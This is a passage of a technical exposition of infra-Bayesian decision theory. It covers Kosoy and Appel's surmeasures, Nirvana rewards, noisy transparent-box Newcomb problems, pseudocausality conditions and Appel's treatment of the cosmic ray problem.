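Any Nirvana history with positive weight must have the label "possible". A history with zero weight can have either label. Kosoy and Appel write the weight of a possible zero-weight history as 0+, an infinitesimal amount. The definition doesn't need a theory of infinitely small numbers, because the label records which zero-weight histories are possible. Adding an amount b of guaranteed utility to a surmeasure gives an *a-surmeasure*, just as adding it to a measure gives an a-measure.

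Murphy treats any possible Nirvana as worth infinity to the agent, even if its weight is 0+. For the agent in the table, the limit of the wrong guess is now:

- weight 1 on "empty, two-box, $1,000", and
- weight 0+ on "full, one-box, Nirvana".

This has infinite value, so the jump has gone and Murphy avoids the wrong guess in the limit too.

To make this precise, Kosoy and Appel define a new distance between a-measures, which they call the *surmetric*:

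d_s((m₁, b₁), (m₂, b₂)) = max( d(m₁, m₂) + |b₁ − b₂|, γ^t )

Here d is the usual distance between measures, which is small if we can turn one into the other by moving little weight or by changing only late parts of histories. The number γ is between 0 and 1, and t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one a-measure and impossible under the other. If no such history exists, the second term is zero.

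Under the usual distance, the wrong guess with a tiny ε is very close to "empty, two-box, $1,000" without Nirvana. Under the surmetric, they are not close, because "full, one-box, Nirvana" is possible only in the first. If γ is 0.9 and that history has length 2, the distance between them is at least 0.9² = 0.81, however small ε is. The wrong guess therefore no longer converges to the possibility without Nirvana as ε goes to 0.

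Theorem 1 says that surmeasures are exactly what this distance requires. If we start with ordinary measures and add a limit for every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to each other under the surmetric, we get the space of surmeasures and nothing else. (Kosoy and Appel state the theorem for *sa-measures*, which generalise a-measures by allowing some negative weights if b is large enough to compensate. Nirvana histories can't have negative weight.)

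The theorem also shows that the surmetric gives the same notion of closeness as the usual one with an added rule. Under this rule, if a sequence of measures approaches one where a particular Nirvana history is impossible, that history must be impossible in every measure from some point in the sequence onward. So we can block the bad limits by changing the distance, adding this rule or introducing infinitesimal weights, with the same result.

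### Theorem 3.2

A *surcausal* hypothesis is a causal hypothesis that uses a-surmeasures instead of a-measures. Each possibility must still come from something that responds consistently to every policy, in this case a *survironment*. This is an environment that can also give some observations with probability 0+, after which Nirvana is certain to come eventually.

Kosoy and Appel modify Nirvana injection to turn an acausal hypothesis into a surcausal one. Ordinary injection adds Nirvana after any history where a longer policy takes a further action. If such a history has zero weight, so does the Nirvana added after it, and nothing remains to deter Murphy. The modified injection labels that Nirvana "possible", which gives it weight 0+.

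In the full-box version, take the partial policy "two-box if empty", which leaves the response to a full box open. One of its possibilities is "empty, two-box, $1,000", which comes from the agent that always two-boxes. Now extend the policy by adding "one-box if full":

- Ordinary injection leaves the possibility unchanged. The new policy's set then includes an empty box and $1,000 with no Nirvana attached, which is the bad outcome that hard-coding let in.
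- The modified injection adds "full, one-box, Nirvana" with weight 0+. The possibility now has infinite value, so Murphy avoids it.

Theorem 3.2 extends this to every acausal hypothesis. As with Theorem 3.1, Kosoy and Appel state it for hypotheses defined on stubs. It has three parts:

- Modified injection turns any acausal hypothesis into a surcausal one.
- Deleting every possibility where Nirvana has positive or infinitesimal weight then recovers exactly the original acausal hypothesis.
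- Deleting Nirvana in this way from any surcausal hypothesis leaves an acausal one.

Proposition 1, which turns causal hypotheses into sets of weighted environments, also works for surcausal hypotheses and survironments. For the full-box version, we can therefore return to the table of guesses and put infinity in every entry where the guess is wrong. Each policy's worst case then comes from a correct guess and equals its true payoff: $1 million for both policies that one-box when the box is full, $0 for two-boxing if it is full and one-boxing if it is empty, and $1,000 for always two-boxing.

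The reward must be infinite because a finite reward multiplied by an infinitesimal probability is still infinitesimal and couldn't offset even a one-dollar gain to Murphy. Gelb's method of treating a contradiction as missing probability has the same limitation, since no ordinary probability is missing when the agent never sees a full box.

Survironments also have the drawback that an agent can't always learn from experience which one it is in. If two survironments differ only in which Nirvana histories have weight 0+ and which are impossible, they give the same observations with probability 1, however long the agent plays, so the agent's hypothesis must already include the difference. Kosoy and Appel present surmeasures as optional for this kind of problem. Anyone who dislikes them can use the acausal belief function directly, and by Theorem 3.2 the agent will rank its policies the same way.

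## Transparent boxes when the predictor sometimes errs

A perfect predictor never shows a full box to an agent that could prove him wrong with it. In a variant that Gelb analyses, he sometimes does. He still fills the box for any agent that would one-box on seeing it full, but he now also fills it with probability ε for an agent that would two-box. With ε at 1%, the four policies have these results:

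| Policy | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full, $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Full, $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 99%: empty, $0. 1%: full, $1,001,000 | $10,010 |
| Always two-box | 99%: empty, $1,000. 1%: full, $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Always two-boxing earns an average of $1,000 + $1,000,000ε, so one-boxing when the box is full is the better policy as long as ε is below 0.999. An updateless agent therefore one-boxes when it sees a full box.

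Evidential decision theory had no clear answer when the predictor was perfect, because nobody took both boxes after seeing a full one. When the predictor sometimes errs, a few people do, and they leave with $1,001,000. An evidential agent that sees a full box compares this with the $1 million from taking only that box, and takes both, as a causal agent does. Both agents average $11,000.

Practice alone doesn't correct this. Suppose a learning program keeps a running average of what each action has earned after each observation. After a full box, taking both has always earned $1,000 more, so the program learns to take both, and the predictor then leaves most of its boxes empty. Bell and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2021, which Aryal and colleagues cite. If the environment responds to the policy, programs that learn the values of actions can settle only on *ratifiable*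 policies, meaning policies whose actions still look best once the environment has responded. One-boxing from a full box is not ratifiable, because taking both looks better once the box is full.

### One play

If contradicting a guess earns an infinite reward, the Nirvana trick works here for any ε above zero. An agent wrongly taken for a two-boxer now has some chance of seeing a full box and reaching Nirvana, so Murphy avoids that guess.

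The same happens with every other harmful guess, and each policy's worst case equals its true average in the table.

Mistakes have this effect only if they let the agent reach the situation that the wrong guess is about. Suppose the predictor instead sometimes leaves the box empty for an agent that would one-box, but never fills it for one that would two-box. An agent wrongly taken for a two-boxer still never sees a full box, so it can't refute the guess, and the trick fails as it did with a perfect predictor.

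A finite reward gives a different result. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for $1,001,000 and 1 for $0, with other sums in proportion. The loss from receiving $1 million is then α ≈ 0.001, and the loss from receiving $1,000 is β ≈ 0.999. A contradiction counts as a loss of 0, as before.

If Murphy guesses that the agent always two-boxes, the two policies that two-box from an empty box do equally badly:

- An agent that always two-boxes finds the box empty with probability 1 − ε, for a loss of β. Otherwise it finds the box full and gets $1,001,000, for a loss of 0.
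- An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full also finds it empty with probability 1 − ε, for a loss of β. Otherwise it contradicts the guess, which again counts as a loss of 0.

Both have a worst-case loss of (1 − ε)β, which is 0.989 when ε is 1%. The two policies that one-box when the box is empty have a slightly higher loss, 0.99, because Murphy can leave them with nothing in 99% of cases. In a single play, the agent is therefore indifferent between the first two policies, although one really earns $1 million and the other earns $11,000.

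The tie depends on how the losses are scaled. A contradiction is worth exactly as much as the best real outcome, $1,001,000, which a two-boxer gets when the predictor fills the box by mistake. If a contradiction were worth even one dollar more, the agent would prefer to one-box from a full box, however small ε was. Setting the scale so that no real outcome reaches a loss of 0 would achieve this. But the agent would still value the game at about $11,000, so it would accept $12,000 to skip a game in which it could win a million.

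### Many plays

Repeating the game breaks the tie in favour of the better policy. In Gelb's model, Murphy makes a new guess for each episode, and the agent's loss is the mean over all episodes. If the agent contradicts a guess in any episode, the whole history has probability zero, so its losses from earlier and later episodes no longer count either.

With two episodes, an agent that always two-boxes still has a mean loss of (1 − ε)β, or 0.989. If the agent instead one-boxes only when the box is full, and Murphy guesses both times that it always two-boxes, a history survives only if the box is empty both times. This has probability (1 − ε)², so the mean loss is (1 − ε)²β, or 0.979. Murphy can't inflict a greater loss on this policy, so the agent now prefers it to always two-boxing.

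Gelb extends this to n episodes. If Murphy guesses wrong every time, the loss is (1 − ε)ⁿβ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Murphy does better by guessing correctly in most episodes, and the loss then approaches α, the true loss of the policy.

She doesn't calculate the best mixture of right and wrong guesses, but her formula extends to it easily. Suppose Murphy guesses wrongly in k of the n episodes. The history survives with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. If it survives, the agent has a loss of β in k episodes and α in the others. The mean loss is:

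(1 − ε)ᵏ × [ (k/n)β + (1 − k/n)α ]

Setting k = n gives her formula. It makes no difference which episodes Murphy chooses, or whether he adapts his guesses as he goes, because every surviving history looks the same to him. Maximising over k with ε at 1% gives the worst case for an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full:

| Episodes | Murphy's best number of wrong guesses | Mean loss | Value per episode |
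|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | $11,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | $20,900 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | about $635,000 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | about $964,000 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | about $997,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | $1,000,000 |

Always two-boxing has a mean loss of 0.989, or $11,000 per episode, in every row.

Murphy never makes more than about 100 wrong guesses, because each one reduces the history's chance of surviving by 1%. An 11th wrong guess raises the share of bad episodes by a tenth, which more than offsets that reduction, but a 101st raises it by only a hundredth, which doesn't quite offset it. After 99 wrong guesses, about 37% of the probability survives, so Murphy can inflict roughly 37 episodes' worth of damage in total. The longer the game lasts, the less this damage affects the mean.

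Eventually, even one wrong guess is too many. It has a 99% chance of costing the agent $999,000 in that episode. It has a 1% chance of a contradiction, which counts as if every episode had paid $1,001,000. That is $1,000 per episode more than the agent really earns, so the two sides balance when:

0.01 × 1,000 × n = 0.99 × 999,000

This gives n = 98,901. From that many episodes on, Murphy gains nothing by guessing wrongly, and the model gives the policy its correct value of $1 million per episode. If ε were 0.01%, this would take almost 10 million episodes. If ε is zero, the agent can't refute the wrong guess however many episodes it plays.

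Repetition also helps with the earlier example of a mugger whose coin lands heads only 10% of the time. In one play, the finite reward made the game look worth $1,000 to an agent that pays, so the agent would have accepted $2,000 not to play. Over three plays, Murphy's best plan is to guess wrongly each time, and the loss is 0.9³ × 0.990, or about 0.722. The game then looks worth $2,710 per play, so the agent would turn down $2,000 per play. The true value is $8,990 per play.

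These are all calculations that assume the agent already uses the right model. Aryal and colleagues tested their program against a predictor that errs, but only with a closed box, where the agent sees nothing before it chooses. In that game, the predictor's mistakes change the expected payoffs, but the trick works without them.

### A condition on the decision problem

Repeated play leads the agent to the best policy in the noisy game, but not in the game with a perfect predictor. A theorem that Gelb credits to Appel and Kosoy gives a general condition under which repetition is enough to learn the best policy. It applies to *Newcombian problems*, in which a single policy-dependent environment, written ν, repeats in episodes of fixed length, and every complete episode has a loss between 0 and 1.

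Running policy π in ν gives a probability distribution ν^π over complete episodes. A policy π is optimal if it minimizes expected loss under ν^π. In the noisy game, both policies that one-box when the box is full are optimal, with an expected loss of α.

The theorem requires the problem to be pseudocausal, in the sense used earlier to compare the two versions with a perfect predictor. This means that there is an optimal policy π\* such that every policy whose results π\* could also have produced is optimal too. Without this condition, an agent following an optimal policy could receive a suboptimal policy's results without ever having a chance to show that it was following a different policy.

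To check the condition in the noisy game, let π\* be the policy of one-boxing only if the box is full. Always one-boxing produces "full, one-box, $1,000,000", which π\* could also produce, but always one-boxing is optimal too. The other two policies, always two-boxing and two-boxing only if the box is full, sometimes produce "full, two-box, $1,001,000", which π\* could not. The condition therefore holds.

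If ε is zero, the episode "full, two-box, $1,001,000" has no probability, and the condition fails, as it did in the previous section.

### The theorem about patient agents

The theorem uses an unlimited number of episodes and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The losses in the first, second and third episodes have weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ and (1 − γ)γ², and so on. The weights add up to 1, and as γ approaches 1, the loss in a distant episode counts almost as much as the loss in the next one.

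Let M be Gelb's model of the problem, with a new guess from Murphy in each episode. If the Newcombian problem is pseudocausal, then as γ approaches 1:

1. The difference between the lowest possible loss in M and the lowest possible loss in the real problem goes to zero.
2. If an agent's loss in M approaches the lowest possible loss in M, its loss in the real problem also approaches the lowest possible there.

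The second part matters more for the agent's behaviour, because the agent chooses its policy using M, but the real problem determines the results.

The second part of the theorem follows from the first. Murphy can always guess correctly, so a policy's loss in M is never lower than its real loss. Therefore, if the lowest loss in M approaches the real optimum, any policy that is nearly optimal in M is also nearly optimal in reality.

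To prove the first part, let L\* be the lowest expected loss in one real episode, and suppose the agent follows π\* in every episode. If π\* has no chance of contradicting some guess π, then π would really produce everything that happens under this guess, and π\* could produce it too. By pseudocausality, π is optimal, so the agent's loss is L\* even if the guess is wrong. Any guess that raises the loss above L\* must therefore make some probability disappear.

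There are only finitely many guesses for an episode. Let c be the largest share of probability that can survive a harmful one, which must be less than 1. (In the noisy game, c is 1 − ε.) If Murphy makes m harmful guesses, the agent's total loss has two upper limits:

- It is at most cᵐ, because no more probability than this survives and no loss is greater than 1.
- It is at most 1 − γᵐ(1 − L\*), which is the loss if the first m episodes go as badly as possible and the rest have a loss of L\*.

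If m is large, the first limit is close to zero. If m is small, m bad episodes add little to the loss of a sufficiently patient agent, and the second limit is close to L\*. Murphy therefore can't keep the loss above L\* by any fixed amount as γ approaches 1.

The argument fails for the perfect predictor because a guess that the agent always two-boxes does harm without making any probability disappear. Then c equals 1, so the first limit no longer falls as m grows.

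The theorem doesn't specify how patient the agent has to be. Suppose ε is 1% in the noisy game and the agent one-boxes only if the box is full. Murphy's best plan is to make his wrong guesses at the start, where they carry the most weight. This makes the loss about 0.035 if γ is 0.999 and about 0.004 if γ is 0.9999, compared with a true loss of 0.001. The agent has to be more patient if mistakes are rarer, and the theorem doesn't help an agent that plays only once, as the tie in a single play shows.

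The definition also assumes that the predictor responds only to the agent's policy for the current episode. A predictor that fills today's box based on how the agent will act next week doesn't fit unless today and next week are part of the same episode.

### How the definitions of pseudocausality differ

Kosoy and Appel's 2020 condition requires that an outcome possible under one policy also be possible under any other policy that could produce it. The condition applies to a belief function and does not depend on losses. For a single policy-dependent environment, it implies the condition for Newcombian problems.

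To prove this, start with the belief function that gives each policy π the single a-measure (ν^π, 0). Suppose it satisfies the 2020 condition. Let π\* be any optimal policy, and let π be a policy whose results π\* could also produce. The condition then requires (ν^π, 0) to be in the set for π\*. The only member of that set is (ν^π\*, 0), so ν^π and ν^π\* are the same distribution. The two policies have the same expected loss, and π is therefore optimal as well. (The standard padding doesn't affect the proof. It can't add another a-measure that has both total weight 1 and b = 0.)

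This proves slightly more than the Newcombian condition asks for, since it works for every optimal policy and whatever the losses are.

The converse is false. Suppose the agent in the full-box version with a perfect predictor doesn't care about money, so every outcome has a loss of 0.5. All four policies are then optimal, and the Newcombian condition holds trivially. But the 2020 condition still fails, because it ignores losses.

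The 2021 condition from XOR blackmail is stricter. It assigns utility 1 to a contradiction and requires that a wrong prediction never be worse for the agent than a right one. The noisy game violates this condition even when the agent has ordinary preferences for money. If ε is 1%, an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full has an expected utility of 0.011 when the predictor mistakes it for a two-boxer and 0.999 when the predictor is right.

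If each policy's set contains only its true outcome, the three conditions classify the problems as follows:

| Problem | 2020 condition | 2021 condition | Newcombian condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, closed box | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | Yes | No | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | No | No | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version, 1% errors | Yes | No | Yes |
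| Transparent boxes, full-box version, perfect predictor | No | No | No |
| The same, with a constant loss | No | No | Yes |

An agent doesn't necessarily choose badly in a problem that fails the 2021 condition. Adding the results of wrong guesses to each policy's set, as with XOR blackmail, always satisfies the condition, and the additions matter only if they change the worst cases. They don't in counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, XOR blackmail or the empty-box version. In the noisy full-box version, they lower the value of the policy "one-box only if the box is full" from $1 million to $11,000, which is the same error that a single play with a finite reward produces.

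The 2020 condition is the relevant one for turning a belief function into a set of environments using infinite Nirvana, and it does not depend on what the agent wants. The Newcombian condition is enough for an agent with fixed losses and a long time to play, but it can stop holding if what the agent wants changes. For example, if the agent with the constant loss came to care about money, its problem would stop being pseudocausal, even though the boxes and the predictor had not changed.

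## The cosmic ray problem, and where the Nirvana reward comes from

An obvious objection to the Nirvana trick is that the reward is arbitrary. In the stories about boxes and coins, the agent gets no reward for proving a predictor wrong, and the theory seems to add one only because it produces the right answers. The history gives this objection some support. In 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa made formalising the trick one of three requirements for their theory, so the trick came before the mathematics meant to justify it.

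Appel replied in 2021 that nobody has to add the Nirvana reward. If the agent starts with a belief about the whole world, including its own behaviour, and predicts the result of each choice by updating that belief on the choice, then the natural infra-Bayesian update gives maximal utility to everything the choice rules out. Appel tried this approach on the *cosmic ray problem*, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which also evaluates choices by updating on them.

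### Updating on a choice

A belief function takes the agent's policy as input, but an ordinary forecast does not. A probability distribution over how tomorrow will go, for example, already includes some probability that the agent takes the bus. To use this forecast to decide whether to take the bus, the agent has to update on "I take the bus" and look at the resulting probabilities.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues for evaluating choices this way. It argues that if an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action differ from its expectations conditional on taking that action, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose the agent money.

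An infra-Bayesian update also needs a value for the outcomes it excludes. In the coin game, the agent that saw heads counted what its policy would have earned on tails, which was reasonable because tails could have come up under the same policy. But if the agent updates on going right, it excludes the outcomes of going left, which its decision has made impossible. Appel thinks the agent stops caring how good those outcomes would have been. They should all get the same value, and with utilities between 0 and 1, the simplest candidates are 0 and 1.

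Zero may seem the natural choice, since it amounts to throwing the excluded outcomes away. But it works badly with the worst-case rule. Suppose the agent's set contains two distributions, A and B, which give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If the event happens, expected utility is 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. After updating on the event, the values are:

| | Excluded outcomes count as 0 | Excluded outcomes count as 1 |
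|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.18 + 0.8 = 0.98 |
| B | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.2 = 0.44 |
| Worst case | 0.18, from A | 0.44, from B |

If excluded outcomes count as 0, A is the worst case because it assigns the event a low probability, even though outcomes are good under A when the event happens. A distribution that assigned the event a probability of one in a million would lower the worst-case value almost to 0. If excluded outcomes count as 1, the worst case is B, which assigns the event a high probability. This is closer to how evidence ought to work, because the agent pays most attention to the possibilities that fit what it has learned.

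### The value of a contradiction

Appel also has a more general argument for 1. Adding a possibility to a set can lower its worst case but never raise it, so a subset's value is at least as high as that of the full set. When the agent combines pieces of information, it keeps only the possibilities that fit all of them, which makes its set smaller. If the pieces contradict each other, no possibility is left. Appel writes this empty set as ⊥ ("bottom") because it lies below every other set when they are ordered by inclusion.

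If utilities can be any real number, ⊥ is the empty set, and its value, the minimum over that set, is infinity by convention. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, ⊥ is equivalent to a single a-measure with no weight on any history and b = 1, so its value is 1. These two values are the infinite and finite Nirvana rewards from earlier sections.

Proposition 1 of the 2021 version (a different result from the 2020 Proposition 1, which is about environments) states that, for any set of possibilities and any event L, replacing every outcome outside L with ⊥ and leaving the rest unchanged is equivalent to the update that counts excluded outcomes as 1.

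The proof is short. Let f be any utility function. An outcome inside L is still worth f, and an outcome outside L is now worth 1, because that is the value of ⊥. The worst case after the replacement is therefore:

E(f on L, and 1 outside L)

where E is the worst-case expectation over the original set. The update computes the same thing, since it moves all the weight outside L into b at a value of 1 per unit.

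Nirvana is therefore the value assigned to a contradiction. Appel blames much of the 2020 version's awkwardness on combining an infinite reward with utilities between 0 and 1, which required treating Nirvana as a special kind of event with its own rules.

This answers the objection only for someone who already accepts the worst-case rule. An agent that judges a set by its best case gives a contradiction the lowest possible value, because a contradiction is an empty set, with no member to raise the value. This fits the earlier result that an optimist needs an infinite penalty where a pessimist needs an infinite reward.

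### Rays that strike whoever goes right

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. The agent reasons that taking the better action would mean cosmic rays had corrupted it, and that it should then pay a large sum to have itself reset. An evidential agent therefore judges the better action to be bad and avoids it, which confirms its belief that only a corrupted agent would take it.

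An agent that is certain of its action has a related problem, because it can't condition on taking any other action when those actions have probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein note that making the agent uncertain about its action partly solves this, but they find the fix unsatisfactory because it leaves correlations between the action and the cosmic rays that have nothing to do with what the action would cause.

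In Appel's version, the agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. If cosmic rays strike, they reverse its action and corrupt its later decisions, leaving it with a utility of 0. The agent assigns probability 0.999 to going left unharmed and 0.001 to going right because of the rays. An evidential agent therefore expects a utility of 0.4 from going left and 0 from going right, so it goes left.

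If we give the infra-Bayesian agent this same distribution and count excluded outcomes as 1, it gets:

- Left: 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006
- Right: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

The agent goes right, but for a bad reason. Almost all of the 0.999 comes from contradicting its own forecast. Its utility is 0 in the only outcome where the forecast was that it would go right.

The same reasoning could lead to disaster. Suppose launching nuclear weapons has a utility of 0 and not launching them has a utility of 0.9. An agent that assigns probability p to not launching values not launching at 0.9p + (1 − p) and launching at p. Its reason to launch grows with its confidence that it won't launch, and it launches if p is greater than about 0.91.

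Appel's remedy is to use more than one distribution. There are two natural ways to do this for the cosmic ray problem, and they describe different worlds.

In one hypothesis, going right causes the rays to strike. The set contains one possibility where the agent certainly goes left and is unharmed, and another where it certainly goes right and the rays strike. The first is worth 0.4 and the second 1 if the agent goes left, and they are worth 1 and 0 if it goes right.

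In the other, the agent is free to choose, and rays strike with probability 0.001 whatever it intends. The set again contains two possibilities:

- The agent intends to go left. It goes left unharmed with probability 0.999 and goes right because of the rays with probability 0.001.
- The agent intends to go right. It goes right unharmed with probability 0.999 and goes left because of the rays with probability 0.001.

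Updating on going right gives 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999 under the first possibility and 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 under the second. Going left is similar, so the results for all three descriptions are:

| Description | Go left | Go right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single distribution | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Going right summons the rays | min(0.4, 1) = 0.4 | min(1, 0) = 0 | Left |
| Free choice, rare rays | min(0.4006, 0.999) = 0.4006 | min(0.999, 0.5005) = 0.5005 | Right |

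The agent chooses sensibly under both descriptions that use a set. It goes left if going right causes the damage, and right if the rays are an independent and unlikely accident.

Much of the infra-Bayesian agent's success here comes from describing the problem well. An evidential agent would also go right if it started with even odds on its two intentions, since it would then expect 0.4995 from going right and 0.3996 from going left. But an evidential agent must assign odds to its own behaviour and chooses wrongly if they become lopsided, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need such odds.

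### No single probability for one's own action

*Diagonalisation* means acting against a forecast of one's own behaviour. If an agent uses a single distribution, diagonalisation can affect its choice long before it is nearly certain what it will do. Suppose the cosmic ray agent assigns probability p to going left unharmed and 1 − p to going right because of the rays. Going left then has expected value 0.4p + (1 − p) and going right has expected value p, so the agent goes right whenever p is greater than 0.625.

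With a set of distributions, an action gets a large bonus only if *every* distribution in the set makes it unlikely. If even one distribution makes the action certain, that distribution gets no bonus and will usually be the worst case, so the agent judges the action by its actual consequences.

An unlikely action can still matter if it would go badly enough. Suppose the agent certainly follows some policy under one possibility and gets 0.8. Under another, it follows the policy with probability only 0.3 and then gets 0.1. After updating on the policy, the second possibility is worth 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. Despite the 0.7 bonus, the second possibility is still the worst case, because 0.73 is less than 0.8.

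A prior over several hypotheses also limits diagonalisation. Suppose that under a hypothesis with prior weight 0.1, the agent certainly won't take some action. Another hypothesis, with weight 0.9, includes a possibility in which the agent certainly takes the action and gets nothing. The first hypothesis adds a bonus of 0.1 to the action's value and the second adds 0, so the action is worth only 0.1. The agent will take it, contradicting the first hypothesis, only if its other options are worth no more than 0.1.

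The agent has no probability for its own action, which may seem odd because it presumably knows more about that than about anything else. Appel justifies this by arguing that the agent can use its forecast as an input. It can read off what its beliefs imply about its action, do some further computation and act differently. Relative to the forecast, the agent is an adversary with more computing power, and infra-Bayesianism uses sets without probabilities for that kind of uncertainty.

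If contradictions instead have infinite value, updating deletes every possibility that gives *any* weight to the excluded outcomes. In the description with free choice and rare rays, each possibility gives some weight to both directions, so updating on either direction deletes both possibilities. Left and right are then both worth infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer either, even though the infinite reward dealt correctly with rare coin flips in counterfactual mugging.

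We can avoid this by treating the intention as the agent's choice and the reversal as something the world does to it, as in the earlier setup for exploration. Updating on "intend to go right" then leaves one possibility unchanged and excludes the other. With either reward, intending to go left has a value of 0.3996 and intending to go right has a value of 0.4995.

### Proofs and logical inductors

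Other decision theories also include a rule for agents to act against their own forecasts. In *modal decision theory*, an agent chooses by looking for mathematical proofs of what would follow from each action. This is risky because anything follows from a false statement. If the agent could prove that it won't go right, it could also prove that going right would earn any amount. The usual safeguard is to have the agent take any action it proves it won't take. If its axioms are consistent, it will then never find such a proof.

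A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a given program will do. An agent that uses one to predict its own action can form bad beliefs about actions it never tries. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this with an agent that outputs either 5 or 10 and receives that number as its utility. The agent can keep choosing 5 because it never observes what happens when it chooses 10. Logical-inductor agents therefore need some random exploration, so that no action's probability becomes negligible.

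Appel sees the same behaviour in all three theories and regards modal decision theory as a special case of the infra-Bayesian framework. But the modal rule applies only when an action is provably impossible, and logical-inductor agents explore to keep an action from becoming almost impossible. The infra-Bayesian bonus needs no separate rule and grows steadily as an action becomes less likely.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this difference may matter. An agent gets 5 for action 2. For action 1, it gets 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't. It takes action 1 only if it can prove from those axioms that it would get 10 for action 1.

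Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, action 1 is better, but the agent takes action 2. To see why, suppose it took action 1. It would have found a proof that action 1 yields 10, and the axioms would also prove that it takes action 1. The axioms would then prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms like these can do that only if they are inconsistent, in which case action 1 yields 0. The axioms therefore prove that taking action 1 yields 0.

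This has the same structure as the cosmic ray problem, with inconsistent axioms in place of the rays. The better action looks bad to the agent because it would take that action only if its reasoning had broken down. The modal safeguard doesn't help, because it needs a proof that the agent won't take action 1, and there is no such proof if the axioms are consistent.

The *Troll Bridge* problem has a similar structure. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. The agent therefore takes crossing as evidence that its reasoning is faulty, and does not cross even though the bridge is safe. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats this as a serious problem for evidential decision theory, despite the betting argument for that theory.

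### Four kinds of hypothesis

Updating on a choice turns a belief with no slot for the agent's action into one that has such a slot. Appel calls these *third-person* and *first-person* hypotheses. Each kind can describe a whole history at once, which is *static*, or give rules for what happens next, which is *dynamic*. This makes four types:

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | A set of possibilities for the whole history of the world | A set of starting states, and a rule for the next state |
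| First-person | A belief function, from policies to sets of possibilities | A set of starting states, and a rule for the next observation and state, given the agent's action |

The first-person dynamic type is an *infra-POMDP*, a POMDP whose rules can return a set of a-measures instead of a single probability distribution.

We go from third person to first person by updating on the agent's policy, or on its next action in the dynamic case. We go back by assuming complete uncertainty about what the agent will do and collecting the results of every choice. We go from dynamic to static by applying the rules repeatedly and recording what happens.

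Going from static to dynamic is harder, and Appel has no method that works for every kind of state. The 2021 theorems solve this by making the hidden state a *destiny*, a complete history of actions and observations treated as already fixed. All the uncertainty is then about which destiny is real, and the only rule is that it unfolds one step at a time.

In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, for example, the third-person static hypothesis contains two possible destinies, "one-box, $1,000,000" and "two-box, $1,000". Updating on one-boxing leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into a contradiction, so one-boxing is worth $1 million. Updating on two-boxing does the reverse, so two-boxing is worth $1,000. These values match those from the original belief function, and collecting the results for both policies recovers the two destinies.

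If we draw the four types as the corners of a square, the square *commutes* when every route between two corners gives the same result. Moving between corners then neither loses nor adds information, and the four hypotheses are versions of one belief. Appel proves that a square commutes for each of the three classes of belief function, but each class needs a different kind of state.

### Acausal hypotheses: destinies with a policy attached

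For acausal belief functions, a state consists of a policy and a destiny that the policy could produce. When the agent updates on having a particular policy, every state with a different policy becomes a contradiction. The square commutes for *every* belief function, so these states can record any dependence on the policy.

The converse requires that we get the original third-person hypothesis back when we update it on each policy in turn and combine the updated hypotheses with complete uncertainty about the policy. Appel interprets this to mean that the hypothesis must be a system of counterfactuals, with results for each policy and no forecast of which policy the agent has.

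This condition excludes some descriptions of the cosmic ray problem. The single distribution fails because updating it on left and right and recombining the results gives two a-measures, with b = 0.001 and b = 0.999, that are not equivalent to the original distribution. The description where going right summons the rays passes. The description with rare rays passes if the choice is the agent's intention. If the choice is the direction the agent ends up going, this description narrowly fails because the update adds a bonus of 0.001.

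### Pseudocausal hypotheses: destinies alone

For pseudocausal belief functions, a state is just a destiny, with no policy included. The agent can therefore update only on the destiny being one that its policy *could* produce, and no longer on having a particular policy.

In counterfactual mugging, this is enough to reproduce the Nirvana trick. With the earlier utilities (0 for −$100, about 0.01 for $0 and 1 for $10,000), the set contains two distributions over destinies, one for an agent that pays on heads and one for an agent that refuses. Updating on each policy gives:

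| | Payer's distribution | Refuser's distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent pays, and both worst-case values equal the true values. We didn't hard-code any policies or add a reward. The payer's bonus in the second column comes from excluding "heads, refuse, $0", a destiny that a payer can't produce. The resulting belief function also contains the results of wrong guesses, as the 2021 pseudocausal condition requires.

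The full-box version with a perfect predictor shows why some problems need the policy in the state. If an agent one-boxes only when the box is full, updating on the destinies it could produce does not rule out "empty, two-box, $1,000", so its worst case is still $1,000. If each destiny has a policy attached, this one belongs to the agent that always two-boxes. Updating on the policy then excludes it, leaving a worst case of $1 million.

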